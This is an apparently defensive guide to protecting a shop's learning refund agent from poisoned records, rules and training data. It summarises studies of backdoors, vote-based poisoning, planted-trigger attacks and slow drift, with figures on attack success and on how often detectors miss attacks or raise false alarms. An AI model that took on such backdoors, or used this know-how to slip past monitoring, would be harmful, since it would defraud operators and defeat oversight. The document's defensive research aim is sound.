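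Next, the reviewer should work out when the rule holds and add those conditions to it. For the kettles, this means naming the recalled batch and the date the recall ends. The reviewer should also give a reason for each condition, because an unexplained one, such as a special phrase in the order note, may be an attacker's trigger.

Testing should concentrate on cases where the rule shouldn't apply. The shop can take a case that meets all the conditions and change one fact at a time, such as the batch, the product, or the purchase date, moving it to after the recall. It should run each case with and without the draft rule, so the reviewer can tell new mistakes from ones the agent already made. The corrected rule must also still work for the recalled kettles, since a reviewer can prevent mistakes by narrowing a rule until it no longer helps. The shop's fixed test set can supply some of the cases,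 but it won't include situations that first arose last week.

A clean result on a few test cases is only weak evidence that a lesson is safe. If the agent makes no mistakes in 20 independent cases, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 clean cases, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Testing more ordinary cases won't uncover a trigger that none of them contains, so the shop also needs someone to read the lesson's wording.

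A named person with authority over refunds needs to approve any rule that affects money. This includes any rule that changes who gets a refund, how much they get or what proof they must give, even if the text never mentions money. For example, "Don't ask loyal customers for a receipt" removes a check on payments, though it sounds like advice on manners. The shop could review changes to greetings or spelling more lightly, provided somebody other than the distilling model decides which changes are minor.

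### How many source records to read

A reviewer may also want to look at the batch behind a rule. If 3 of the 30 records are planted and the reviewer reads 5 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − C(27, 5) / C(30, 5) = 1 − 80,730 / 142,506 ≈ 43%

Reading 10 raises this to 72%. But the reviewer may see a planted record without recognising it. A single late refund may look like an ordinary mistake, and the reviewer may need to see at least two to suspect a pattern. The table also gives the chance of seeing two or more, and the chance of recognising at least one if the reviewer recognises each planted record they see half the time, independently of the others.

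| Records read | At least one planted | At least two planted | At least one recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 72% | 25% | 43% |
| 15 | 89% | 50% | 58% |
| 20 | 97% | 75% | 71% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Reading every case would take a lot of time. If the shop adopts the policy check as its success label and stores about 900 cases a week, it will have 30 batches. At two minutes a case, reading 10 from each batch takes 10 hours a week, and reading all 900 takes 30.

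The shop can save much of this time by reading the records that support a proposed rule instead of a random sample. If the draft about late coats is based on four refunds and three are planted, a reviewer who reads those four will see all three. This depends on an accurate list of sources, and a distilling model may leave some out when it lists its own. The shop can check the list by distilling the batch again without the listed records. If the same rule comes back, other records in the batch are supporting it.

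A reviewer who reads every record may still miss the planted ones. The table's 50% chance of recognizing a planted record is an assumption, and the chance could be close to zero when the planted successes are true, because each refund for a recalled kettle is correct. In that case, the reviewer has to judge whether the rule follows from its records by looking at the rule's conditions and how it performs outside them.

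### What reviewers are likely to catch

The available measurements cover reviews done by language models. In a test on mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues had a language model check inputs and memories for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. This review cut the success rate of four earlier attacks to below 15%. It reduced the success rate of Obsessive Experience Poisoning only from 59.14% to 40.29%, because the individual cases contained little for the reviewer to flag.

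Questioning whether a lesson applied generally worked better. In one version, the agent searched for a wider range of test cases before adopting the lesson. In the other, several agents debated it first. The table compares the success rates.

| Task | No defence | Search for wider cases | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59% | 37% | 29% |
| Medicine | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Tool use | 72% | 46% | 31% |

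Debate cut the attack's success rate by roughly half or more in every field, but the attack still succeeded in more than a fifth of cases. A shop could reasonably use a model to look for exceptions and prepare the review sheet, as long as the model's approval alone can't put a refund rule into effect. The extra model calls would be affordable because they happen once per rule, not once per customer.

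A more capable model isn't necessarily a safer choice for distilling or reviewing lessons. In the mathematics test without a defence, the attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded in 31% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with the stronger GPT-4o. They suggest that a model that is better at drawing lessons from experience may also be better at drawing the attacker's lesson. GPT-5.4's relative resistance to PoisonedEvolution shows that stronger models aren't always more vulnerable, so the shop has to test the model it intends to use.

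None of these four studies measured how well people do at this task. A reviewer who knows the shop may spot a missing condition at once, but may also approve the thirtieth sensible-looking rule of the day without much thought. The shop can find out by occasionally slipping deliberately flawed drafts into the review queue, such as a good rule with one condition removed, and counting how many the staff reject. It should include sound drafts too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

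Such a test takes time because a small number of drafts gives only a rough estimate. If staff catch 12 of 20 flawed drafts, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The software must also keep the test drafts from reaching the agent, even if a reviewer approves them.

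## Vetting interactions before they are used for training

A reviewer can read a proposed rule and delete it, but nobody can find and remove the lesson about late coats from the invented shop's retrained model, because training spreads the effect of each record across millions or billions of weights. Deleting a planted record later doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The retrained model also serves every customer, including those whose requests look nothing like the planted one. The shop therefore has to vet records before each monthly retraining, and afterwards it can only judge the lesson by how the model behaves.

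### Imitation and preference training

The simpler way to train on past cases is imitation. For each stored request x and response y, training reduces

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that response. The quantity shrinks as the response becomes more likely, so every record makes its own response more likely, right or wrong.

Preference training uses judgements such as thumbs up and thumbs down. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares a preferred response y₊ with a rejected response y₋ to the same request and reduces

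−log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)]), where r(y) = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the model before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. Training increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only one verdict per response, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

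If the shop trains the model to imitate five-star cases, the model sees few correct refusals, while training on preferences can penalize the model for them. If only 10% of the 95 correct refusals a week earn five stars, as assumed earlier, about 85 do not. If those customers all gave a thumbs down, the shop would be training the model not to refuse about 85 times a week. This can happen without an attacker, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

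### Agents trained on their own successes

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate records of completed tasks and planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. When triggered, the agent leaked the user's private information. One of their two test beds, τ-bench, simulates customer service with tools. The researchers collected training data by having a larger model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, then keeping 4,000 successful attempts. The invented shop chooses its training data in much the same way.

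They tested three attacks: supplying poisoned records directly, tampering with a tool or web page that the larger model uses while producing records, and poisoning the base model before the developer downloads it.

| Where the attacker intervenes | Planted share | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied records | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tools or web pages | 5% in customer service, 2.3% in browsing | 100% | 92% |
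| Base model, followed by clean training | 50% of the earlier training data | Above 90% | Near 100% |

Half is an unrealistic share for supplied records, but a 2% share was enough for a success rate above 80%. Tampering with tools or web pages is the closest equivalent to the attack on the shop, because the attacker never touches the training data. However, the tampering relied on hidden instructions to the larger model, which a planted success doesn't need.

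The attack was not apparent from the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The model completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before training and 43.8% after training on data from the compromised tool. Boisvert and colleagues argue that such gains hide the attack. However, their baseline was the untrained model, so the figures don't show whether an agent trained on clean records would have done better still. A team that compared its new model only with an untrained one couldn't tell either.

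The defences did poorly. Two safety filters, Llama-Firewall and Granite Guardian, flagged poisoned training records no more often than clean ones. The finished retail agent still leaked data every time the trigger appeared, even when the filters monitored it. Watch the Weights, which examines the model's weights, caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless browsing tasks. Boisvert and colleagues had calibrated it on a different kind of data.

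Language models used as judges gave erratic results. GPT-5 mini caught every attack in web browsing without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. GPT-5 nano caught 87.5% of the customer-service attacks but also flagged 59% of harmless cases. Sending data to an outside service can be a normal part of an agent's job, so a judge needs the user's request to tell whether it is an attack. Likewise, a refund looks normal until someone compares it with the order.

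Backdoors can survive clean training, so if the shop starts each month's training from the previous month's weights, it may carry an old poisoning forward indefinitely. It should start each run from the same original model, obtained from a supplier it trusts.

### Votes that change the model for everyone

An attacker may be able to poison preference training with only the access an ordinary user has. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, assumes an attacker who can write prompts and vote on the replies. The attacker prompts the model to give a false or harmful answer some of the time, and votes for that answer when it appears. The votes enter the training data with everyone else's, and the retrained model may then give the same answer to users who never saw the attacker's prompts.

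The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO on 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them planted. On questions with two possible answers, the rate at which the model treated an invented animal as real rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the form of the attack. The rate at which it chose false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. Its score on a short academic test of general ability hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have alerted the operator.

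When asked open questions, however, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news at this dataset size. Even when Hillel and colleagues planted 5,000 of 10,000 examples, it gave the attacker's answer only 16% of the time. But when the attacker promoted an insecure way of writing code, 200 planted examples were enough for the flaw to appear in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can shift a model between behaviours it can already produce more easily than it can teach it a new fact. If so, refunds are an easy target, because every customer-service model can already grant or refuse one.

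The training method also seems to matter. With DPO, the reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the effect in the corresponding KTO experiment was 51% to 65%. The headline figures may therefore not apply to an operator that uses a different method.

The set-up favoured the attacker in other ways. Planted votes made up a tenth of the feedback, and one person could hardly supply that many on a service with millions of users. Commercial providers may also filter feedback in ways the researchers couldn't test. A tenth is more plausible at a small shop, but 200 votes would require 200 cases, and a limit on records per account would stop a single customer well before that.

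### What repeated retraining adds

Those experiments trained a model once, but the shop retrains monthly, and each model helps produce the records for the next. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, ICML 2025) analyses such a cycle. A model produces outputs, users, some of them malicious, pick the ones they like, and the next model trains on those picks.

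Let φ be the share of malicious users. Let u measure how strongly honest users favour an output, and v how strongly malicious users favour it. If users choose among a very large number of outputs, the analysis reduces to

change in E[u] = (1 − φ) · Var(u) / E[u] + φ · Cov(u, v) / E[v]

where E is the average over the current model's outputs. Var(u) is the variance of u, and Cov(u, v) is positive when the two groups tend to favour the same outputs and negative when they favour opposite ones. The first term is never negative, because honest choices improve the next model whenever its outputs differ in quality. The second term is negative if malicious users favour what honest users dislike. When it outweighs the first, the next model is worse.

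Wei and Zhang tested the effect of reversed preference labels on image generators, using simulated users who preferred some classes of picture to others. With honest labels, the average preference score rose over successive rounds. When an attacker reversed the 20% of labels that an algorithm had selected to do the most damage, the score kept falling. Reversing 20% at random did less harm, and the score rose slightly at first before fluctuating.

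Adding real images pulled the model back towards the original mix of images, but not towards what users wanted. Removing outliers isn't safe either. Wei and Zhang warn that it can delete the genuine preferences of minority groups. Their theory assumes that each round of training fits the data as well as possible, which real training may not do.

At the shop, honest customers also like wrongful refunds, so the policy check has to take the honest users' place. In four weeks, the shop receives 400 out-of-policy requests and wrongly grants 20. If the check stores 95% of the correct refusals and 10% of the wrongful grants, the training set contains 361 refusals and 2 grants. If 17 planted grants also get past the check, grants make up 19 of 380 examples. That is 5%, the same rate the shop started with, so the planted records cancel the benefit of the check. If the model copies the proportions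 in its training data, 40 planted grants every month raise the rate to about 10% after the first retraining, and it settles near 12%.

### Whether the share or the number matters

A few planted records may have a substantial effect even when an operator has plenty of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, provides evidence from pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge collection of general text. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

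One hundred planted documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller training stage that corresponds to the shop's monthly run. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

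Other fine-tuning results also suggest that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 planted votes about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a sharp threshold for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. The attack succeeded 31% of the time with 15 planted examples and more than 90% of the time with 23 or 24. With 22, success varied widely depending on which examples were drawn. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), however, the share decided the outcome, since 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

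A plausible explanation is that ordinary data weakens an attack only when it contradicts what the model learns from the planted records. Ordinary records don't contain an attacker's trigger, so they can't contradict what the model learns about it. Most general chat is also unrelated to a false story about the stock market. In contrast, Draganov and colleagues spread a faint preference across all kinds of answers, and clean answers to similar requests could counteract it.

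If this is right, the shop faces both situations. An attacker who wants refunds whenever an order note contains some odd phrase may need only a fixed number of planted records, however large the shop grows. But planted records that teach general leniency about late returns compete with records of correct refusals, so their share of late-return cases matters more.

A large dataset is no protection in itself, as the 250 documents showed. But the figure of 250 can't be carried over to customer conversations, because it applies to one simple behaviour and the attacker wrote each document in full, whereas a customer writes only one side of a conversation. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic later training, or whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions, needs more examples. In one of their experiments, further training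 on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

### Preparing the data

The shop should begin by saving a dated, unchanging snapshot of the exact records it will train on, with their labels and provenance. It should also note the base model and the training settings. Without these, nobody can repeat the run with a suspect source removed, or work out which month's data caused a change. The snapshot should leave out the latest few weeks, so that parcels have time to come back and staff have time to correct labels.

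Next, the shop looks for concentrated sources by counting how many records of each type came from each account, group of linked accounts, channel and outside supplier. Suppose five accounts provided the 40 planted grants, eight each. The limit of one record per account would leave five. Down-weighting is gentler because it keeps all eight records from an account but gives each an eighth of the usual weight in training. Both methods fail against accounts that the shop can't link.

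The next step is to add trusted examples, which are cases where staff have checked the decision, including many refusals. In the example above, the first month's 40 planted grants and the 2 that slipped through make up 42 of the 403 out-of-policy examples. Adding 400 trusted refusals cuts the share of grants from 10% to 5%.

But adding trusted examples can make a triggered behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 number lists that another model had written under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list came from a user called Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

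They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the planted data, the task and the name always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the German. Clean examples of the same task, without the name, settle the matter. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives 0.03 for 5,000 planted examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean ones.

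The experiments used small models and artificial datasets, and most used the same name as the trigger. Still, a similar effect appeared in a simple image classifier, where clean examples raised the backdoor's success from 10% to 61%. Unrelated clean data had a much weaker effect or none. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the planted ones, as the shop's trusted refund cases would.

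The shop should still add trusted examples, since they counter general leniency. But it has to test the model trained on the complete mixture, because a suspicious batch may look harmless when tested alone. It can also strip the training records of anything the decision doesn't require, such as customers' names and free-text order notes. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment.

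### Training twice and comparing

The shop can then train two models from the same base, one with the new month's records and one without. Both need the same settings and about the same amount of training, or a difference between them might not come from the new records. Chance also affects training, as the varying results with 22 planted examples showed, so each run is worth repeating two or three times if the budget allows.

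Both models then decide the same refund cases from the fixed test set. The cases where they disagree are more informative than the average score. Suppose that in 400 out-of-policy cases, the model trained on the new data grants 15 refunds that the other refuses, and refuses 5 that the other grants. If the new data made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 160 cases and the same rates, the split would be 6 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. A small test set can therefore miss a change that would cost the shop money every week.

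The test set should include valid claims and variations built from the new data. If an unusual phrase, product or form of receipt appears repeatedly in the new records but was rare before, staff can add it to ordinary test requests and see whether the decision changes, though this won't find every trigger.

If the model trained on new data is more lenient, the shop can look for the source of the change by splitting that data by source or type of case and retraining with a different part left out each time. This takes a lot of compute for a large model but is practical for a small adapter.

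A model that passes should go into service in stages. For the first week, it can decide every request without acting on the decision, while the old model serves customers. That gives the shop about 100 decisions on out-of-policy requests to inspect at no risk. The shop might then give the new model 5% of real requests. Even if the model granted every out-of-policy request it received, the loss would be about $400 a week, compared with $8,000 after a full release. With only five such requests a week, though, this stage would reveal a collapse but not a small shift. An attacker with a trigger may also wait until the release is complete, so the shop needs to keep the old model ready to switch back to.

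### Keeping refund policy out of training

Much of this effort is meant to keep the model from learning to make wrong decisions. The model doesn't have to learn to make them if the policy check decides and the model only explains the decision. The shop can then train on records that include the decision as an input, so the model learns how to tell a customer that the return period ended twelve days ago without having to learn whether twelve days is too late.

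This arrangement also makes changes easier. The shop can shorten the return period by editing one setting. A model trained on old decisions might keep applying the old period until the shop had collected enough new cases to retrain it, and nobody could confirm by reading the weights that it had stopped.

The separation has to extend to payments. A model trained on friendly conversations might still promise a refund that the check has refused, so the payment system should issue refunds only when the check or authorised staff have approved them. A false promise would then lead to a complaint and perhaps a goodwill payment, but it couldn't trigger a payment by itself. The shop would still have to test the model's replies after each retraining.

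The drawback is that the agent stops getting better at cases that call for judgement. Staff would have to keep deciding those, or the shop could train a separate model to recommend decisions for staff to approve. This is a small loss for a business whose refunds mostly depend on dates and returned parcels. A business that handles mainly disputed damage claims would lose more of the benefit of a learning agent, so it would have more reason to take on the work of vetting its training data.

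## Detecting gradual drift

Checks on records, rules and training data will miss some planted successes, so the shop also has to monitor the agent's decisions. Comparing each week with the recent past works badly when the change is slow. Suppose the agent starts by granting 5% of out-of-policy requests, and the share rises by one point a week. The average of the previous four weeks soon rises just as fast, so each new week is only 2.5 points above it. After 40 weeks the agent would be granting 45% of these requests, and the gap would still be 2.5 points.

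### How far an attacker can move a learned baseline

The theory behind this problem is older than today's agents and concerns much simpler learners. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that averages past data into a centre and flags any new point more than a set radius away. Each point the detector accepts shifts the centre slightly. An attacker can therefore send points just inside the boundary, always on the same side, until the centre has moved far enough for the detector to accept a real attack.

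Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, i the number of attack points, and n the number of points the detector started with. If the detector keeps all its data, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it keeps only a fixed number n of points and drops an old one for each new one, the best attack achieves, at least on average,

D = i/n

With 1,000 starting points, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps everything, because each new point counts for less than the one before. It takes about 3,000 with a fixed window, where every new point has the same weight. Kloft and Laskov credit the first result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. They point out that a detector that keeps everything also adjusts poorly to legitimate change, which is the reason for using a window. Changing the rule for which old point to drop didn't solve the problem.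 In simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate even when the detector dropped the point most similar to the new one.

Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest points pull the centre back towards its original position. The average movement per new point is then

[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This falls to zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), so on average the centre never gets further than that. An attacker with 5% of the data can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% by 0.25, however long the attack lasts.

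There is a catch, because a centre that has moved far enough starts to exclude honest points, which then stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a cut-off. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest data, the operator stops the learning and restores a safe earlier state. The limit on the average movement becomes

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker with 5% of the data and a cut-off at 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, barely more than before.

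Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web traffic and 20 types of attack on web servers. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attempt failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

A refund agent doesn't work by averaging points, so none of these limits applies to it directly. Their most important assumption, that honest data pulls the learner back, may also fail. At the invented shop, honest customers give five stars to wrongful refunds, so if star ratings are used as the label, honest ratings push the agent in the attacker's direction. The attacker's share also has to be measured among similar cases, where it can be far larger than in the whole record. Still, the theory gives a good reason to limit how much each customer can contribute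 and to compare the agent with a baseline that new data can't change.

### Counting wrongful refunds against a fixed baseline

To set such a baseline, the shop measures the share of out-of-policy requests that the agent grants during a trusted period, then compares each later week's share with that figure. It should count these grants from the order data, since star ratings wouldn't show them.

Even if the true share stays at 5%, the weekly figure will vary by chance. For 100 requests, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

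√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the share exceeds the baseline by three standard errors, which puts the limit here at about 11.5%. If the share rises by one percentage point a week, it passes this limit in week 7, at 12%. By then the agent has granted 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 extra refunds, worth $2,240.

Comparing each week with only the previous one works much worse. Both figures vary by chance, so an alarm requires a jump of about 9 points, while the real rise from one week to the next is one point. The chance of any alarm in the first seven weeks is about 10%.

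Sampling also delays detection. If staff audit 25 of the 100 requests, the limit rises to about 18%, and the trend passes it in week 14, after 105 extra refunds worth $8,400. This calculation is rough because the shop expects only 1.25 wrongful grants in 25 cases. Four wrongful grants would be 16% of the sample and five would be 20%, so the alarm goes off only at five or more. Without drift, that would happen in about 0.7% of weeks, roughly five times as often as the three-standard-error rule implies.

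A cumulative-sum test does better by adding up small excesses from week to week. If x is the number of wrongful grants this week, the running total S changes as follows:

new S = max(0, old S + x − 7)

The allowance of 7 is a little above the normal 5, so ordinary weeks pull S back towards zero. The shop raises an alarm when S reaches 6. As the weekly count goes from 6 to 7, 8, 9 and 10, S is 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes in week 5. For the audit of 25 cases, an allowance of 2 and an alarm at 4 give a similar test.

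| Test | Trend reaches the limit | Extra refunds by then | Chance of an alarm by week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly limit, all 100 requests | Week 7 | 28 ($2,240) | 87% |
| Cumulative sum, all 100 requests | Week 5 | 15 ($1,200) | 97% |
| Weekly limit, 25 audited | Week 14 | 105 ($8,400) | 45% |
| Cumulative sum, 25 audited | Week 9 | 45 ($3,600) | 56% |

The last column allows for chance variation, which often sets off the alarm before the trend alone would. Without drift, each test would give a false alarm about once every three to four and a half years. The cumulative sum is better at both sample sizes, but checking all 100 requests helps more than changing the test.

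A baseline measured over four weeks would include only about 20 wrongful grants, so it could easily be a percentage point too high or too low. Twenty weeks of data would more than halve that error. If an attacker was already active during the baseline period, the baseline includes the damage, so staff should also ask whether 5% is an acceptable error rate.

Drift in one type of case can barely change the overall error rate. Suppose 10 of the 100 requests concern coats returned late, and the agent starts wrongly granting 4 of those while its error rate on the rest stays at 5%. The overall error rate rises only to 8.5%, well below the weekly limit. At the old error rate, 4 or more wrongful grants among 10 requests would happen about once in 1,000 weeks. The shop should therefore count common types separately, with stricter limits for each, because more tests mean more false alarms. Ten independent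 tests that each give a false alarm in 1% of weeks would together produce at least one false alarm in nearly 10% of weeks.

### Drift that comes late or unevenly

Real drift may look quite different from a steady rise of one point a week. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, one of the researchers reports that evaluations of individual steps could miss slow-drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect.

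The article gives no detection rates, so it can't show which monitor would have caught these attacks or how early. It does suggest that one reassuring week is a poor reason to close an investigation. A cumulative sum helps here because one good week lowers the total but doesn't necessarily return it to zero, although a long quiet period will.

Drift can also speed up. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where an agent retrieves the original planted entry again, from propagation, where later sessions write the planted content into new or previously harmless entries. Propagation could make the rise at the shop start slowly and then accelerate. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated service agent that changed abruptly after a long stable period. The cumulative sum would also catch such a jump, since 13 wrongful grants in one week are enough to set it off.

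### A fixed test set

The shop keeps a fixed set of test cases with known correct decisions outside the learning loop, and runs the agent on them after every update to the records, rules or model. Unlike live monitoring, these tests can detect errors before the agent makes them with real money, and they don't depend on what customers happen to ask for.

Most of these cases should lie near the boundary of the policy, because an agent that becomes slightly more lenient will change its decisions there first. It may start to accept a coat returned two days late long before it accepts one returned a year late. Cases are most useful in pairs that differ in one fact, such as a coat returned on the last permitted day and the same coat returned a day later. An agent that grants both refunds has become too lenient, and one that refuses both has become too strict. The set should also cover each common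 product and reason for a refund, and include some clear cases, since a failure on one of those means the drift is already serious.

The number of cases matters here as much as in the weekly count. If the agent made errors on 400 out-of-policy cases at the same rate as on real requests, the three-standard-error limit would fall to about 8.3%, and the trend would pass it in week 4, after 10 extra refunds worth $800. A set full of borderline cases will have a higher error rate from the start, though, so the shop must measure a separate baseline for it.

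The test has to use the agent's current records, rules and model, or it can't detect what the agent has learned. But the system must run it on a copy of them and write nothing back. If a test case entered the store with its correct answer, the agent could retrieve it and pass that case while getting similar ones wrong. The shop should search the store for near-copies of test cases before each run. It should also hide the cases from the people and programs that write the agent's rules, because they might fit the rules to the test.

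The set goes out of date as products and policies change. The shop might replace a tenth of the cases every few months with recent disputes that staff have settled, altering the details. At each update, it should test the agent on both the old and new versions, so that nobody mistakes harder questions for a change in the agent. It should keep a core of older cases for as long as the policy behind them applies, since replacing the whole set with recent cases would bring back the moving baseline.

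A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single failure doesn't prove drift. Staff can run the failed case five times with the current agent and five times with an earlier saved version. If the earlier version refuses the refund every time and the current one grants it four times, the agent's behavior has probably changed. Several such failures involving the same product or argument are much stronger evidence.

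### Ruling out innocent causes

The shop could see more wrongful refunds even if the agent hadn't changed. Suppose 20 of the 100 out-of-policy requests are normally only a day or two late, and the agent wrongly grants 15% of those and 2.5% of the other 80. That makes 3 + 2 = 5 wrongful grants. In a season of late deliveries, 60 of the 100 requests might be only a day or two late. At the same rates, the agent would wrongly grant 9 + 1 = 10.

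A policy change can have a similar effect. If the shop extends its return period for the holidays but forgets to update its refund-checking software, the software will count correct refunds as wrongful. Other innocent causes include a product recall, a stricter auditor and a supplier's update to the underlying model.

The shop can tell many of these causes apart by running the fixed test set, especially if it runs the set twice, once with the agent's current records and rules and once with those it saved when it set the baseline.

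| Cause of the rise | Test with current records and rules | Test with saved records and rules | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries or another change in requests | No change | No change | Compare error rates within each type of request |
| Policy change missing from the checking software | No change, or failures only on affected cases | No change | Compare the software and the expected answers with the current policy |
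| Stricter auditor | No change | No change | Have two people audit the same cases |
| New version of the model | More failures | More failures | Rerun with the old version, if it is still available |
| Drift learned from records | More failures | No change | Examine the new records and rules |

If the shop retrains the model on its own records, it also has to save the model, because otherwise learned drift would affect both tests. An unchanged score doesn't rule out an attack on cases outside the set. An attacker might time the attack for a busy season, when staff expect the figures to rise.

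The last row covers both poisoning and drift without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes tests of office assistants and tool-using agents under ordinary conditions. Both kinds of agent committed more violations with memory than without it, and the rate rose as they accumulated more. Randomising the order of the material did not remove the increase, which indicates that the accumulated content caused it rather than the order. The tests were designed to separate the effect of memory from changes in the stream of tasks, as the shop's fixed test set does. The shop has to trace where the records behind a rise came from to find out whether somebody planted them.

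### Detectors that work case by case

Weekly counts can show that something has changed, but not which record caused it. A detector that checks individual decisions might detect the problem sooner, provided it doesn't produce more false alarms than staff can handle.

A detection rule can score well in an early test and still flag many harmless cases. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule that flagged any case in which an agent consulted its memory before sending something. Against attacks in which a poisoned agent retrieves information from memory and sends it out, the rule scored 0.9563, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless cases. In a follow-up with 13 models and 4,160 runs, some models routinely consulted their memory before sending harmless messages, and for these models the rule flagged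 between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless cases. A refund agent that retrieves five examples for every request would trigger such a rule every time.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead try to estimate whether a retrieved record causes the agent to act differently. They use "memory drift" to mean the effect of one misleading record on a task, not a change over several weeks. Their method uses the same kind of paired replay as ExpGuard, with and without the suspicious content of a single record.

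For each pair of runs, they record four yes-or-no results:

- The agent's next action changed, for example because it used a different tool or sent something to a different destination.
- An attack that had succeeded no longer did.
- A policy violation disappeared.
- A legitimate task that had failed now succeeded.

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. Then they train a model with about 7 billion parameters to predict the four results from what is known before the action. The record's risk score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. As with ExpGuard, no replays are needed while the agent is serving customers, and a language model rewrites any record that scores above a set threshold.

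The task history was important for judging a record. On AgentPoison, one of three sets of attacks, DriftGuard's main accuracy score fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when Pan and colleagues removed the history, and to 0.39 when they shuffled it. A record that is harmless for one request may mislead the agent on another, as the kettle refund would.

When the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard found 55% to 73% of the harmful records, depending on the set of attacks, at a setting that also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, shown worked examples and asked to rank the same records, found 40% to 56%. But only about 4% to 11% of the tested records were harmful, so 19% to 46% of DriftGuard's flags would be correct at this setting. A shop with fewer planted records would have a higher proportion of false alarms.

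As a live defence, DriftGuard reduced MemoryGraft's success rate from 20–48% across three tests to 4–6%. A-MemGuard reduced it to 7–14%. In all three tests, the agent also completed more legitimate tasks with DriftGuard than without a defence. Frequent false alarms may therefore do limited harm when the response is to rewrite a record, though they would take more time if staff had to review each one.

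DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens (the small units of text that language models process) to each task, while A-MemGuard added 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens. Rewriting took about 80% of DriftGuard's added time. If each of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests counted as one task, DriftGuard would add about a million tokens a week. These figures exclude the replays needed to train the risk model. The shop would have to run those replays on its own cases if the published model didn't suit refunds.

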